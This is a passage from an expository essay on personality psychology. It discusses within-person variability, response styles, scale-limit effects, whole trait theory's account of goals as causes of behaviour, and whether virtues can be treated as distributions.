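| Lindner and colleagues, adjective ratings | 136 people aged 60 to 91 | .54 to .67 |
| Lindner and colleagues, checklist of acts | The same 136 people | .31 to .55 |

In the 2026 study of 1,596 people, about half the variance was between people, so the high figures don't come only from one small sample of older adults.

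The high shares among older adults may reflect how they were measured as well as their age. Retired people may have more regular days and firmer habits than students, but Lindner and colleagues found a large gap between two measures of the same people, which age can't explain. Twice a day for ten days, participants in Switzerland rated how well pairs of adjectives, such as "calm and relaxed", described them over the last two hours. Each evening they also ticked which of 50 acts, such as going out to socialize, they had done that day. For neuroticism, 67 percent of the variance in the adjective ratings lay between people, compared with 31 percent on the checklist.

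Lindner and colleagues think goals and situations may affect feelings and actions differently, but they accept that the wording of the items could also explain the result. When people rate themselves on a broad adjective, they tend to consult their general view of themselves, which hardly changes between morning and afternoon. When they report whether they went out to socialize, they only have to recall what they did that day. A researcher could therefore probably get a high between-person share by choosing broad items, without any change in how people behave.

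The reporting period should matter too, because a report on a longer period averages over more moments. If single moments have a between-person share of .20 and each report averages four independent moments, the variance within people falls to a quarter and the share rises to .50. Neighbouring moments resemble each other, so lengthening the period from half an hour to two hours would raise the share by less than this. The length of the period clearly wasn't decisive in the Swiss study. Its evening checklist covered a whole day but still gave lower shares than the two-hour ratings for every trait except openness, where the two were nearly equal.

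Asking people about very short periods doesn't guarantee large swings, either. Gori and colleagues asked two students, whom they call Bob and Alice, to describe themselves "right now" up to 24 times a day for about a week. The students' personality ratings varied slightly more than their emotion ratings, which agrees with Fleeson's comparison. But on a 7-point scale, the typical standard deviation of the personality ratings would be only about 0.8 for Bob and 0.9 for Alice. Two people are too few to establish a trend, and individuals, rating scales and schedules all affect the result.

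Measurement error, by contrast, lowers the between-person share, because a slip of the finger on the screen counts as variation within that person. Suppose a fifth of the variance lies between people and half of the remainder is error. Without the error, the between-person share would be a third. The share also depends on who takes part. A group of similar students will have similar averages and therefore a low share, even if each student varies no more than anyone else.

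These differences change how much we can learn from meeting someone once. Suppose we compare two people from the study of more than 900, with a typical gap between their average levels of extraversion, each at a randomly chosen moment. The less extraverted person would be acting more extraverted about 36 percent of the time. The same calculation with the older adults' adjective ratings gives about 12 percent. In those ratings, people's average extraversion had a standard deviation of 1.17 on a scale from 0 to 6, while a typical person's own ratings had a standard deviation of 0.80. In 2001, Fleeson found the opposite among students, whose extraversion varied more within a typical person than their averages varied between people.

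Both of the Swiss measures still showed stable differences between people, though not equally. With about ten adjective ratings in each half of the study, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts correlations of .92 to .95 between the halves, and the actual correlations were .91 to .96. On the checklist, the formula's predictions were much too high for neurotic acts (.69 predicted, .43 actual) and disagreeable acts (.70 predicted, .44 actual). These were the rarest acts on the list, and on an average evening participants ticked about 1.2 of the ten neurotic acts and 0.7 of the ten disagreeable ones. If such acts come in bad spells, one spell could account for most of a person's total in one half and none of it in the other. Averages of rare acts may therefore need a longer record than averages of common ones.

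The variance within people can also reflect personality. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* describes studies that divided this variance further. Dutch and Italian students rated their Big Five traits in a wide range of situations. Stable differences between people, situations that affected everyone alike, and people's distinctive reactions to situations each accounted for about 12 percent of the total variance. A distinctive reaction is, for example, when one person is agreeable in a quarrel and disagreeable during a game, while another is the reverse. In another study of Dutch students, which added ratings by peers, stable differences and distinctive reactions each accounted for about 20 percent. An intraclass correlation counts only the stable differences as lying between people, so it would show no difference between Mischel's two men, who are aggressive towards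 opposite kinds of people.

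## Whether variability is itself a trait

Fleeson suggested treating variability as a personality variable because the spread of each student's ratings was stable from one half of their reports to the other. That stability could also come from how people use rating scales. Suppose Iris and Jakob behave alike, talking a lot on Friday and hardly at all on Monday. Iris likes definite answers and rates the two days 7 and 1, while Jakob rates them 5 and 3. If both keep rating this way, her standard deviation will be three times his in every such week.

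Psychologists call a habit like this a response style, a tendency to use a rating scale in a certain way whatever the question is about. Iris's style is extreme responding, a preference for the ends of the scale. Because the habit is stable, collecting more reports doesn't average it out, and the estimated standard deviation becomes more precise but stays too large.

### Cartoon characters and telephone numbers

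If the spread of Iris's self-ratings comes from her behaviour, it should be largely unrelated to the spread of her ratings of a cartoon character. Baird used this idea in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Measurement of Intraindividual Personality Variability* (2006). He found that people whose self-ratings were inconsistent across roles or over time also gave more varied judgments of unrelated things.

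*The Role of Response Styles in the Assessment of Intraindividual Personality Variability* (Baird, Lucas and Donnellan, 2017) reports two studies of this kind, with 149 and 202 participants. In both, people rated their own personality in several contexts, rated how satisfied they were with 25 neutral things, such as their telephone number, and judged four characters from *The Simpsons* on ten characteristics. Those in the second study also rated their personality and feelings daily for two weeks. The spread of people's self-ratings correlated moderately to strongly with the spread of their ratings of the neutral things and the characters.

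Changeable people may really feel differently about different objects, so the second study also had participants rate the weather. Because they lived in the same city and rated the same two weeks for sun, wind, rain and cold, any difference in spread should have come from how they used the scale. But these correlations were only .08 to .22. The researchers pointed out that it had hardly rained and that the temperature had swung so much that everybody's ratings of cold were bound to vary. That may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

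In *On the Role of Response Styles in the Study of Intraindividual Variability*, Nestler, Geukes and colleagues examined the question in two more experience-sampling studies. According to *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality*, later work reproduced the original links except those with the weather. That work also exposed a weakness in the test. If ratings of cartoon characters and telephone numbers both reflect the same habit, people whose ratings vary widely for one should also vary widely for the other. The correlation was .47 in one study but ranged from .02 to .39 in two others. Either the habit is weak or these ratings measure it badly.

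### Ratings of images

*Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* describes a larger test, for which the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 399 British adults aged 18 to 84 and sent them five surveys a day for a week. Participants rated their positive and negative feelings in every survey, their personality twice a day and their self-esteem once a day. They had described their personality with friends, with family, with a romantic partner and with strangers in a longer survey beforehand.

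For the comparison, participants rated three sets of images on 7-point scales. One set showed greys from very white to very black, another varied in blurriness and the third varied in colour vividness. Participants rated 14 images of each kind in the first survey and two of each kind on every day of the study. The researchers then correlated the spread of the image ratings with the spread of five kinds of self-rating, once for the first survey's images and once for the daily ones, which made ten tests.

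Only one of the ten correlations was significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. It was .13, between the image ratings in the first survey and the descriptions of personality in different company. Two correlations with the spread of feelings were also .13 and would have been significant without the correction. The correlations for daily personality ratings, the closest to Fleeson's data, were .04 and −.05.

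The image ratings may have been a poor measure of response style, which would make these correlations too low. The spread of people's image ratings in the first survey correlated at .40 with the spread of their daily image ratings. If we treat .40 as the measure's reliability, the largest correlation rises from .13 to about .21 (.13 divided by the square root of .40), and response style would account for about 4 percent of the variance in the spread of people's personality ratings. The researchers also note that one week may not represent a person's life, and that two personality ratings a day may miss much of the variation.

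They also propose a different interpretation of the earlier evidence. Most words for personality and emotion describe something desirable or undesirable, and satisfaction ratings are also evaluative. Someone whose evaluations swing between favourable and unfavourable would vary widely on all of these, even without a tendency to choose extreme ratings. The swings wouldn't affect ratings of a grey square, which is neither good nor bad. On this interpretation, the correlation between self-ratings and cartoon ratings reflects something real about the person.

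However, the questions about images also had fairly obvious answers, unlike the other questions. Iris can call herself extremely talkative after an ordinary evening more easily than she can call a medium grey very black. An extreme style might show only where the question leaves room for it, in which case both readings predict the weak results for images. To separate the two readings, researchers would need questions that are vague but not evaluative, such as how heavy a colour looks. Even if the evaluative reading is right, a wide spread needn't mean changeable behaviour. A man might rate the same remark as friendly when he is pleased with himself and as cold when he isn't.

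Research on emotions gives the response-style reading more support. In *Affect dynamics or response bias?*, Henninger, Menegola and colleagues (2025) combined ten experience-sampling datasets with 1,254 participants. They measured extreme responding from separate questionnaires, mostly about personality traits such as conscientiousness, and statistically separated it from the traits themselves. People who responded more extremely on these questionnaires also had more variable emotion ratings. The researchers found no link between extreme responding and inertia, the degree to which a feeling carries over to the next report. They had earlier found the same pattern in an experiment with more than 1,300 people, in which a reward task controlled how good participants felt on average.

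That is better evidence of a response style than the cartoon ratings are, but it doesn't rule out the rival interpretation, because conscientiousness items are evaluative too. It also concerns emotions, and in the British data the spread of emotion ratings had slight positive correlations with the spread of image ratings, while the spread of daily personality ratings showed no such correlation. There is therefore more reason to suspect bias for moods than for the personality states in whole trait theory.

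### How the average limits the spread

A second problem would remain even if everyone used the scale in the same way. A person whose ratings average 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 cannot vary as much as one whose ratings average 4, because there is so little room above 6.5.

The exact limit on the variance follows from the scale's range. Every rating *x* lies between 1 and 7, so (*x* − 1)(7 − *x*), which equals 8*x* − 7 − *x*², is never negative. If the person's mean is *m*, averaging over all the ratings shows that the average of *x*² is at most 8*m* − 7. The variance is the average of *x*² minus *m*², so it can't exceed 8*m* − 7 − *m*², which equals (*m* − 1)(7 − *m*). A person reaches this limit only if every rating is a 1 or a 7.

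| Mean rating | Largest possible variance | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.24 |
| 6.5 | 2.75 | 1.66 |

Few people come near the limit, but the end of the scale restricts their ratings long before they reach it. Without the cap at 7, someone with a mean of 6.5 who varied as much as a typical person does in extraversion would have many ratings above 7.

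The limits of a rating scale can create a correlation between people's average ratings and their variability that has no psychological cause. Most people rarely feel very bad, so their average ratings of negative feelings are close to the bottom of the scale. People with somewhat higher averages have more room to vary, so a researcher would find that unhappy people are more changeable even if the floor of the scale were the only reason.

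In 2018, Merijn Mestdagh and colleagues proposed a correction called the relative variability index. It divides a person's standard deviation by the largest one possible for that person's mean, so it runs from 0 to 1. Grace, whose emotional stability averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, scores 0.8 / 2.83, or 0.28. Henry, who averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 1.2, scores 1.2 / 3, or 0.40. Henry is still the more variable of the two, but by a slightly smaller ratio than before the correction.

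The index gives odd results near the ends of the scale, where the divisor is tiny. Suppose someone answers 7 on 59 occasions and 6 on the sixtieth. The standard deviation is 0.13 and the largest possible with that average is 0.32, which gives a score of about .41. By this measure, a person who departed from a single answer once, by one point, is as variable as Henry. The index measures a person's variability as a share of the most their average allows, which may not be what we want to know about people with extreme averages.

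*Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* relies mainly on another method. The researchers predicted each participant's standard deviation from their mean and its square, then kept the difference between the actual and predicted values. A positive difference indicates that the person varied more than others with a similar average. For daily personality ratings, the corrected and uncorrected figures correlated at .99, so the correction hardly changed who counted as variable. For negative feelings, the correlation was .77. The problem is serious for emotions that people seldom report but minor for most personality ratings, because their averages lie further from the ends of the scale.

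### Spread from week to week in older adults

Lindner and colleagues correlated the two halves of their ten-day Swiss study for standard deviations as well as for averages.

| Trait | Adjective ratings: averages | Adjective ratings: standard deviations | Checklist of acts: averages | Checklist of acts: standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | .96 | .69 | .43 | .29 |
| Extraversion | .95 | .82 | .64 | .34 |
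| Openness | .93 | .67 | .83 | .24 |
| Agreeableness (disagreeable acts on the checklist) | .91 | .54 | .44 | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | .96 | .69 | .74 | .33 |

Standard deviations were less stable than averages in every row. On the checklist, how much a person varied in the first half of the study poorly predicted how much they varied in the second.

This may mean only that the records were short. The checklist came once a day, so each half contained about five evenings. A typical participant's standard deviation for extraverted acts was 1.89, and chance would shift an estimate from five evenings by about 0.67 (1.89 divided by the square root of 8). After we remove chance from the figures for the whole study, participants' true standard deviations differed by about 0.5. Squaring 0.5 and 0.67 gives variances of 0.25 and 0.45, so even if nobody's variability changed, the halves should correlate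 at only 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45), or .36, which is close to the actual correlation of .34.

The calculation assumes that reports are normally distributed, and it fails for rare acts. For disagreeable acts, it predicts .81, but the actual value is .24. As with the averages, one bad evening could dominate half of a person's record, so we can't tell from the data whether these people's variability changed.

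The adjective ratings give the firmest evidence of stability, especially for extraversion. The average extraversion rating was 3.47 on a scale from 0 to 6, close to the middle, so the ends of the scale can't explain much of the .82. They could explain more of the .69 for neuroticism, where the average was 1.12, because a person who stays near zero in both halves will have a small standard deviation in both.

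### Asking people for their own range

Asking people how variable they are would be much easier than experience sampling, but their answers agree only weakly with their momentary reports. People know their averages much better. In the British study, participants rated at the end of the week how much of each emotion they had felt, and these ratings correlated at .85 for negative and .91 for positive feelings with the averages of their momentary reports. Questionnaires about changeability, with items such as "My beliefs about myself seem to change very frequently", correlated at only .14 to .30 with the corrected spread of the matching reports.

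Those questionnaires ask about changeability in general terms. Kloft, Snijder and Heck (2024), in *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses*, asked about it more directly with a dual-range slider, which has two handles on a line from 0 to 100. For an adjective such as "sociable", a respondent might set the lower handle at 40, for situations where it fits badly, and the upper at 90. The midpoint of 65 estimates the person's average, and the width of 50 estimates how much they vary.

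The researchers gave the slider to 224 people, mostly students, who used it to describe their past year on adjectives for extraversion and conscientiousness, and did so again six to eight weeks later. The widths were fairly stable, correlating at .81 for extraversion and .73 for conscientiousness across the two occasions. By the standard Fleeson applied to experience sampling, people seemed to differ reliably in how much they varied.

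But the widths for extraversion and conscientiousness correlated with each other at .94 on the first occasion and .96 on the second, while the midpoints correlated at only about .3. These figures are higher than correlations between raw answers would be, because the statistical model removes measurement error. People who gave a wide range for how talkative they were also tended to give a wide one for how tidy they were. Kloft and colleagues think respondents probably have a preferred width and use it whatever the adjective. A further analysis found some stability specific to each trait, but with wide margins of error, and they conclude that the slider may not be a good way to measure variability. They didn't compare the widths with experience sampling, so we don't know whether people who set wide ranges also act more variably.

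The slider results give reason for caution about split-half correlations in general. A correlation of .8 shows that researchers have measured something stable, but it could just as easily be how people answer questions as how they behave.

### General and trait-specific variability

If variability is a trait, people might have one general level of it or a separate level for each of the Big Five. Researchers have tested this by predicting people's standard deviation on a trait from their earlier standard deviations on all five. Kloft and colleagues report that Fleeson found in 2001 that the earlier standard deviation on the same trait was by far the best predictor and the other four added little, while Baird, Le and Lucas found nearly the opposite when they compared reports six to nine months apart. In the latter study, standard deviations on the other traits explained 26 to 38 percent of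 the variance, and the standard deviation on the same trait added only 3 to 14 percent.

The difference in timing may account for some of this. The two halves of Fleeson's records covered the same few weeks, so a student rehearsing a play would have had an unusually wide range of extraversion in both. By the next term the play is over, and what persists may be a general tendency to vary. Baird, Le and Lucas took their result as evidence of such a tendency, though a stable response style would produce the same pattern. The British data make a response style less likely to be the main cause. The spread of daily personality ratings correlated at .67 with the spread of positive feelings and .55 with that of negative feelings, but hardly at all with the spread of image ratings.

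Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a general tendency to vary is good for people. Baird recounts that some expected variable people to be better adapted because they can adjust to each situation, while Abraham Maslow and others thought that healthy people resist pressure from situations. In the British study, the corrected spread of daily personality ratings correlated at .02 with satisfaction with life, which supports neither side, and at .30 with brooding over one's troubles. Scores on questionnaires about changeability were much more strongly linked to low well-being, but some of the questionnaire items nearly repeat the well-being items. Fleeson's question of whether variability is a sign of flexibility or a warning sign has no good answer yet, so a wide standard deviation alone is not a reason to judge someone well or badly.

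The claim that people differ lastingly in how widely their self-ratings range is better supported. In Baird, Le and Lucas's data, people's standard deviations correlated over six to nine months at .51 to .66 according to Kloft and colleagues, and at about .70 according to Baird. The best evidence that behaviour is part of the difference comes from Fleeson and Law's laboratory sessions, where observers did the rating, so the targets' own habits with rating scales couldn't affect the results. The standard deviations of those ratings agreed at .70 to .90 between halves. When two particular people are compared, a larger standard deviation for Iris than for Jakob probably means that she is more changeable only if both averages lie well inside the scale, the records are long, and someone other than Iris and Jakob has noticed the difference.

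## Goals and situations as causes of the distribution

In *Whole Trait Theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme account for changes like Ella's, from 6 at nine in the evening to 2 the next morning, by making the causes of states part of the trait. They argue that psychologists should explain the Big Five as well as use them to describe people. On their account, a trait has two separate parts that together form the whole. The descriptive part is the density distribution of states. The explanatory part consists of social-cognitive mechanisms, which are processes such as interpreting an event, expecting a result and pursuing a goal. They also argue that psychologists should identify the mechanisms that produce Big Five states.

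Most of whole trait theory is a proposal about what the word "trait" should cover, but the claim that social-cognitive mechanisms produce the states is empirical and could be false. For example, extraverted states might depend mainly on tiredness or arousal and have little to do with what a person wants or believes.

The explanatory part of whole trait theory accounts for Mischel's example of the two men who are aggressive towards opposite kinds of people. Their goals and beliefs differ, so their whole traits differ even if their distributions of states match.

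Ordinary ideas about traits seem to include the reasons for behaviour too. *The key ingredients of personality traits* (2014) reports nine studies, two of them on other cultures. They found strong associations between traits and combinations of a situation, a behaviour and an explanation. If Ella talks all afternoon because a shop pays her to sell telephones, few people would call her extraverted on that evidence.

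### From the kitchen door to a conversation

Jayawickreme and colleagues name goals, beliefs and identities as internal causes of a change in state, and the situation as an external cause. They also describe an older, more detailed list from the Cognitive-Affective Personality System, which Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed in 1995. It contains encodings (how a person interprets a situation), expectancies and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and competencies.

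One evening, Ella hears voices in the shared kitchen and takes them for a friendly gathering, though she could have taken them for a private conversation. She expects people to be pleased to see her. She has just moved in and wants to get to know her neighbours. She thinks of herself as someone who brings people together, and she knows how to tell a story. So she goes in and talks, and her state is 6. The next morning she is in the library, studying for an exam on Friday. Her beliefs, identity and skills are the same, but her goal is now to finish a chapter, and her state is 2.

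The order could be different, because in Mischel and Shoda's system each of these elements can affect the others. If Ella were in a bad mood, for example, she might hear the same voices as an intrusion.

Independent evidence supports the interpretation step. *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*, a review of research on the judgments that lead to emotions, links extraversion to seeing events as pleasant and helpful to one's goals. In one study it covers, extraverts shifted their attention away from negative pictures. The authors had also expected extraverts to judge themselves better able to cope with events, but the evidence did not support this.

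If the neighbours laugh when Ella speaks and invite her back, the good result reinforces what she did and may strengthen the link between hearing voices in a kitchen and going in. Jayawickreme and colleagues call changes in such links associative processes, and they think many small changes of this kind could add up to a lasting change in personality.

### How one goal could shape a distribution

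Goals could explain more than single states. Suppose Ella and Farid both average 5.3 on extraversion when they are pursuing the goal of getting to know people and 3.3 otherwise, and everything else adds symmetrical variation with a variance of 1. The only difference is that Ella pursues the goal in 60 percent of her hours and Farid in 10 percent of his.

| | Ella | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent pursuing the goal | 60% | 10% |
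| Mean | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.40 | 1.17 |
| Skew | −0.14 | 0.36 |

The difference in how often Ella and Farid have the goal is enough to change the mean, spread and shape of their distributions. Ella's mean is 3.3 plus 60 percent of the two-point difference. The goal adds a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 × 2², or 0.96, to her record and 0.1 × 0.9 × 2², or 0.36, to Farid's. Farid's distribution has a positive skew because his rare sociable hours stretch its upper end.

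In his 2001 studies, Fleeson had looked at another possible source of spread, differences in how strongly students reacted to company and time of day. Both sources could operate together. If Farid pursued the goal as often as Ella does, his distribution would be the same as hers, but a difference in sensitivity would remain even if two people had identical days.

### Goals and states in everyday life

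Kira McCabe and Fleeson tested the link between goals and states in *What Is Extraversion For?* (2012). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Insights Into Personality From Psychological Science*, participants used a hand-held device five times a day for ten days to report how extraverted they were being, which goals they were pursuing and how good they felt. Eighteen selected goals predicted 74 percent of the variance in extraversion states. Goals were strongly related both to moment-to-moment changes in a person's extraversion and to differences in extraversion between people.

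This is a very high figure for psychology, equivalent to a correlation of .86 between the predicted and reported states, and it may be an overestimate. In the two weeks of Palm Pilot reports that Fleeson and colleagues published in 2002, the extraversion states had a reliability of .72, so roughly 28 percent of their variance was measurement error. If the states in the goal study were no more reliable, goals could have explained at most 72 percent of the variance, unless the goal ratings shared some of that error. Either the goal study measured states more reliably, or its ratings of goals and behaviour had some error in common. For example, a participant in a cheerful mood might have given high ratings to both.

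The wording of the goals could also raise the figure, because some goals partly describe the behaviour they are meant to explain. For example, someone who reports trying to entertain people has already partly reported being talkative. As this overlap increases, the goal predicts the behaviour better but explains it less.

McCabe and Fleeson (2015), in *Are Traits Useful?*, extended the work to conscientiousness. In an experience-sampling study, differences in goal pursuit explained almost half the variance in how extraverted and how conscientious people were. That is well below 74 percent, but far more than the roughly 5 percent of variance in a single report that a personality questionnaire would explain, given a correlation of about .23 between the two.

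However, the comparison favours goals, because participants reported their goals at the same moment as their behaviour but filled in the questionnaire days or weeks earlier. A fairer test would compare goals with another momentary report, such as how many people were in the room.

None of these percentages shows that goals cause states. Ella might find herself chatting in the kitchen and conclude, when her device prompts her for a report, that she must have been trying to get to know people. Or the party might cause both the goal and the talking. *Why are you (un)conscientious?* describes a larger, preregistered study in which 244 people reported five times a day for 15 days. The study found both positive and negative links between conscientiousness-related goals and states, but links between reports from the same moment have the same ambiguity, however many people take part.

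### Experiments on goals

McCabe and Fleeson therefore also ran an experiment, and found that pursuing a goal caused people to behave in line with the trait. In a third study, observers confirmed the connection between goals and behaviour, so the evidence for it doesn't depend only on self-reports.

The experiment rules out the possibility that people merely infer their goals from what they have just done, but it can't show how much of everyday behaviour depends on goals. Paying people to run would make more of them run without showing that most runners do it for money. The figure of almost half comes from the correlational study and the causal conclusion comes from the experiment, so together they don't establish that goals cause almost half the variation in extraversion. To support that claim, a researcher would need to change people's actual goals during an ordinary week by about as much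 as those goals normally vary.

*What Is Extraversion For?* also reports that extraverted behaviour partly mediated the link between goals and good feelings, meaning that certain goals went with feeling good partly because they went with acting extraverted. Participants reported all three at once, so the order of events is an assumption. However, Fleeson and colleagues had already tested whether acting extraverted leads to feeling good, in an experiment that also shows how far people can move from their usual behaviour.

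### Acting extraverted on request

For that experiment, Fleeson and colleagues chose 47 students, nearly all of whom had scored in the top or bottom fifth of a large group on an extraversion questionnaire. The students had two discussions in groups of three, each lasting up to ten minutes. The researchers told each student to be bold, talkative, energetic, active, assertive and adventurous in one discussion, and reserved, quiet, lethargic, passive, compliant and unadventurous in the other, in random order. To remind the students that they could act as instructed, the researchers first asked them to write a few sentences about a recent time when they had acted that way.

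The students had two discussions, one about which of ten items would be most useful after an air crash in northern Minnesota and the other about the campus parking problem. Afterwards they rated themselves and each other.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their extraversion at 5.71 on average when told to act extraverted and 2.21 when told to act introverted. This difference of 3.5 points is larger than the gap between the most and least extraverted students in the Palm Pilot study, who averaged 5.35 and 2.47 over two weeks. The comparison is inexact because the students and some of the adjectives were different, but a page of instructions seems to have changed a typical student's behaviour by more than the most and least outgoing students in a class differ from each other.

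Introverts and extraverts did not differ significantly in how much they changed or in how extraverted they acted. With about two dozen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point within one of the conditions. But it would probably have detected a large difference, such as introverts changing only half as much as extraverts.

The other students in the discussion also noticed the change, but they weren't neutral judges, because they had received similar instructions and could guess why someone had suddenly become boisterous. Two observers' ratings of the same person correlated at .82 across the two conditions but at only .23 among people who were acting extraverted. The observers therefore agreed about who was acting extraverted, but much less about how those people differed from one another.

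The result suggests that introverts are usually quiet for some reason other than an inability to be talkative. If everyone can reach both ends of the scale, at least for ten minutes, their averages could differ because some people have a reason to act one way more often than others do, as in the table of Ella and Farid. The experiment doesn't show what that reason is, because it changed behaviour directly instead of changing a goal. It also didn't test whether an introvert could stay talkative for a week. Fleeson and colleagues say they don't mean that faking extraversion is as good as being extraverted.

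The happiness results are hard to reconcile with the idea that good outcomes reinforce behaviour. In the Palm Pilot study, positive feelings rose by 0.66 points on average for each extra point of extraversion, and by 0.20 for the student with the weakest link. The link was somewhat stronger among introverts. If good feelings strengthen the behaviour that produced them, introverts should gradually become extraverts, and few university students should still be introverts.

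Goals and beliefs may explain why introverts don't socialise more, even if doing so would make them more cheerful. An introvert may care more about finishing an essay than about feeling cheerful, or may wrongly expect not to enjoy a party. Talking may also have bad effects that appear only later in the day. The students reported their behaviour, feelings and location, but not what they wanted or expected, so the study can't show which of these explanations is right.

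### Whether a summary can be a cause

Buss and Craik gave traits no explanatory role, and their reason applies to distributions too. Ella's score of 6 at nine in the evening is one of the states that make up her distribution, so the distribution can't have produced it.

Asendorpf (2016), in *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion*, accepts that broad traits are useful for description and prediction but denies that they explain much. He cites a 1959 study that tried to predict which psychiatric patients would relapse after leaving hospital. The best predictor was the thickness of a patient's file, ahead of the diagnosis and the staff's judgments. A thick file reflects long and complicated troubles, but it doesn't show what they are, and thinning it wouldn't help the patient. He thinks conscientiousness predicts long life in much the same way, by combining many separate causes without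 showing what each one contributes.

In a commentary published with Asendorpf's, van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom argue that a total can sometimes be a cause. The total number of people on a train determines how long it takes to find a seat, regardless of how many are women. Personality could work like this for some outcomes. The number of neighbours who know Ella by the end of term may depend on how often she talked to people, not on which evenings she did so.

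This means the distribution can still cause later outcomes, such as friendships or a reputation, but it doesn't cause the states in it, just as the number of passengers doesn't explain why any of them boarded.

Fleeson and Jayawickreme reply that the explanatory part of a trait causes the behaviour. Ella went into the kitchen because of what she believed and wanted, and the distribution records the result. *Whole traits*, their 2021 chapter, develops this position, and its subtitle describes social-cognitive mechanisms as "constituting personality's central variable". If the mechanisms partly constitute the trait, saying that Ella talked because she is extraverted is no longer circular, but it remains vague until somebody specifies which mechanism was involved.

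Baumert, Schmitt and Blum, in another of the 2016 commentaries, think a trait can explain behaviour only if its definition doesn't mention that behaviour. They cite Fleeson and Jayawickreme's approach as one way to write such a definition. For example, extraversion might be defined as the strength of associations in memory between social cues and certain responses. A researcher could then train people to strengthen these associations and see whether they talk more.

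Asendorpf could accept all of this and still ask why we need the broad trait. If Ella talks to make friends and Farid talks to make sales, their goals explain their behaviour, and "extraversion" is a label for two unrelated causes with similar results. To answer him, whole trait theorists need to show that the mechanisms behind talkative, bold and energetic behaviour have something in common.

Wood, Gardner and Harms (2015), in *How Functionalist and Process Approaches to Behavior Can Explain Trait Covariation*, proposed that behaviours go together because they serve the same functions. For example, boldness and talkativeness are both useful to a person who wants to influence a group. Jayawickreme and colleagues point to neural network models by Stephen Read and colleagues (2010), in which one system for approaching rewards and another for avoiding threats were enough to generate the structure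 of the Big Five. The simulations show that a few motivational systems could produce broad traits, but not that they do so in people.

Five-Factor Theory, a rival theory, puts traits before goals. According to *A Five-Factor Theory Perspective on Causal Analysis* (McCrae and Sutin, 2018), biological structures produce a person's trait levels. Traits and the environment then produce acquired features of the person, which would include goals and habits, and these affect behaviour in particular situations. On this view Ella wants to meet her neighbours because she is extraverted, while in whole trait theory wanting to meet people is part of her extraversion. Experiments with goals can't settle the disagreement, since both theories imply that a new goal will change what someone does. A more useful test would be whether people who take up sociable goals for a year or two also become more extraverted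 in other parts of their lives.

### Whether the theory could be wrong

Another objection is that the theory can't be falsified, because goals, beliefs, identities and situations can explain almost any behaviour after it happens. For example, someone could explain Ella's talking by saying she wanted company, or her silence by saying she wanted to seem mysterious.

Jayawickreme and colleagues propose two tests. The first is whether people's everyday Big Five states look like something social-cognitive mechanisms could produce, while leaving room for consistency. The second is whether such mechanisms do produce them. The goal experiment passed the second test. A failure would have been less informative, because a defender of the theory could have said that the researchers had picked the wrong goal.

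The theory would face a stricter test if researchers fixed the list of goals beforehand and used it to predict new states. Wilt and Revelle, in *It's About Time*, warn that some of a person's variation may be random and have nothing to do with how people regulate their behaviour. In the invented example, someone who always guesses Ella's mean of 4.5 will typically be wrong by 1.40 points, while someone who also knows whether she is pursuing her goal will typically be wrong by 1 point. If knowing people's goals didn't reduce the error in predicting new reports, the goals wouldn't explain those states, however well they had fitted the old ones.

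Fleeson and Jayawickreme's fifth point, that the mechanisms still have to be identified, is a fair reply while the research programme is young. But *Connecting theories of personality dynamics and mental computational processes* (Ratchford and Jayawickreme, 2025) has since added mental computational processes to the explanatory side. Each addition that doesn't come with its own prediction makes the theory harder to refute.

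The Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation model, a competing account that Gabriela Blum and colleagues published in 2021, is more open to disproof than whole trait theory. It represents behaviour as an S-shaped curve that rises from a lower to an upper limit as the pressure of the situation increases. Most people flee from an extreme threat and stay put when there is hardly any, so personality matters most in between. Because some people flee from almost any threat and others from almost none, the model predicts that people at the extremes of a trait will vary less than people in the middle. Researchers can test this, but on a scale from 1 to 7 the lack of room near the ends would produce the same pattern even if the model were wrong.

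## Whether a virtue can be a distribution

Fleeson developed the distribution view with traits such as extraversion, for which no single hour matters much. An extravert can sit silent through a seminar and still be an extravert. A single act seems to matter more for honesty. Suppose Karin, an accountant, has told clients the truth for twenty years, even when it meant losing their business, but once falsified a set of accounts and ruined the people who relied on them. Many people would refuse to call her honest, even though her truthful days outnumber that one by thousands.

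Psychologists react to their own colleagues in much the same way. After one researcher admitted falsifying data, Fleeson observed in *Is Morality the Dark Matter of Personality Psychology?* that single cases of misconduct "demand so much attention" because morality is so central. If people are right to react this way, a virtue must involve more than a person's average behaviour.

### The case for treating virtues as whole traits

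In a talk on whether their theory works for virtue, Fleeson and Jayawickreme conceded that the evidence for it came from traits that are "not obviously virtues". *Challenging Doris' Attack on Aggregation* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2017) argues for extending the theory to virtues, with compassion as the main example. Acts lie along one dimension of compassion, from murder at the bottom, through failing to volunteer and holding a door open, to giving a kidney to a stranger at the top. Each person's acts form a distribution along this dimension, and the centre of the distribution is the person's level of the virtue.

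For a virtue to be a distribution, people's distributions must have different centres, and each person's centre must stay about the same from week to week. The differences should also matter for how people's lives go. Fleeson and Jayawickreme accept that a virtue also requires suitable motives and beliefs, but they think consistent behaviour has to be established first, because without it there would be little point in asking whether the motives were consistent.

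The Big Five meet the conditions about behaviour. Fewer studies have examined moral behaviour, but their results are similar. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* cites two studies of everyday honesty, fairness, compassion and moral courage in which people who behaved relatively well on one occasion tended to do so on others. Fowers, Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?*, put the consistency of virtue traits over time at .7 to .9, about the same as for personality. The condition about motives remains open, and Fleeson and Jayawickreme describe testing it as the next step.

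### Two weeks of daily reports

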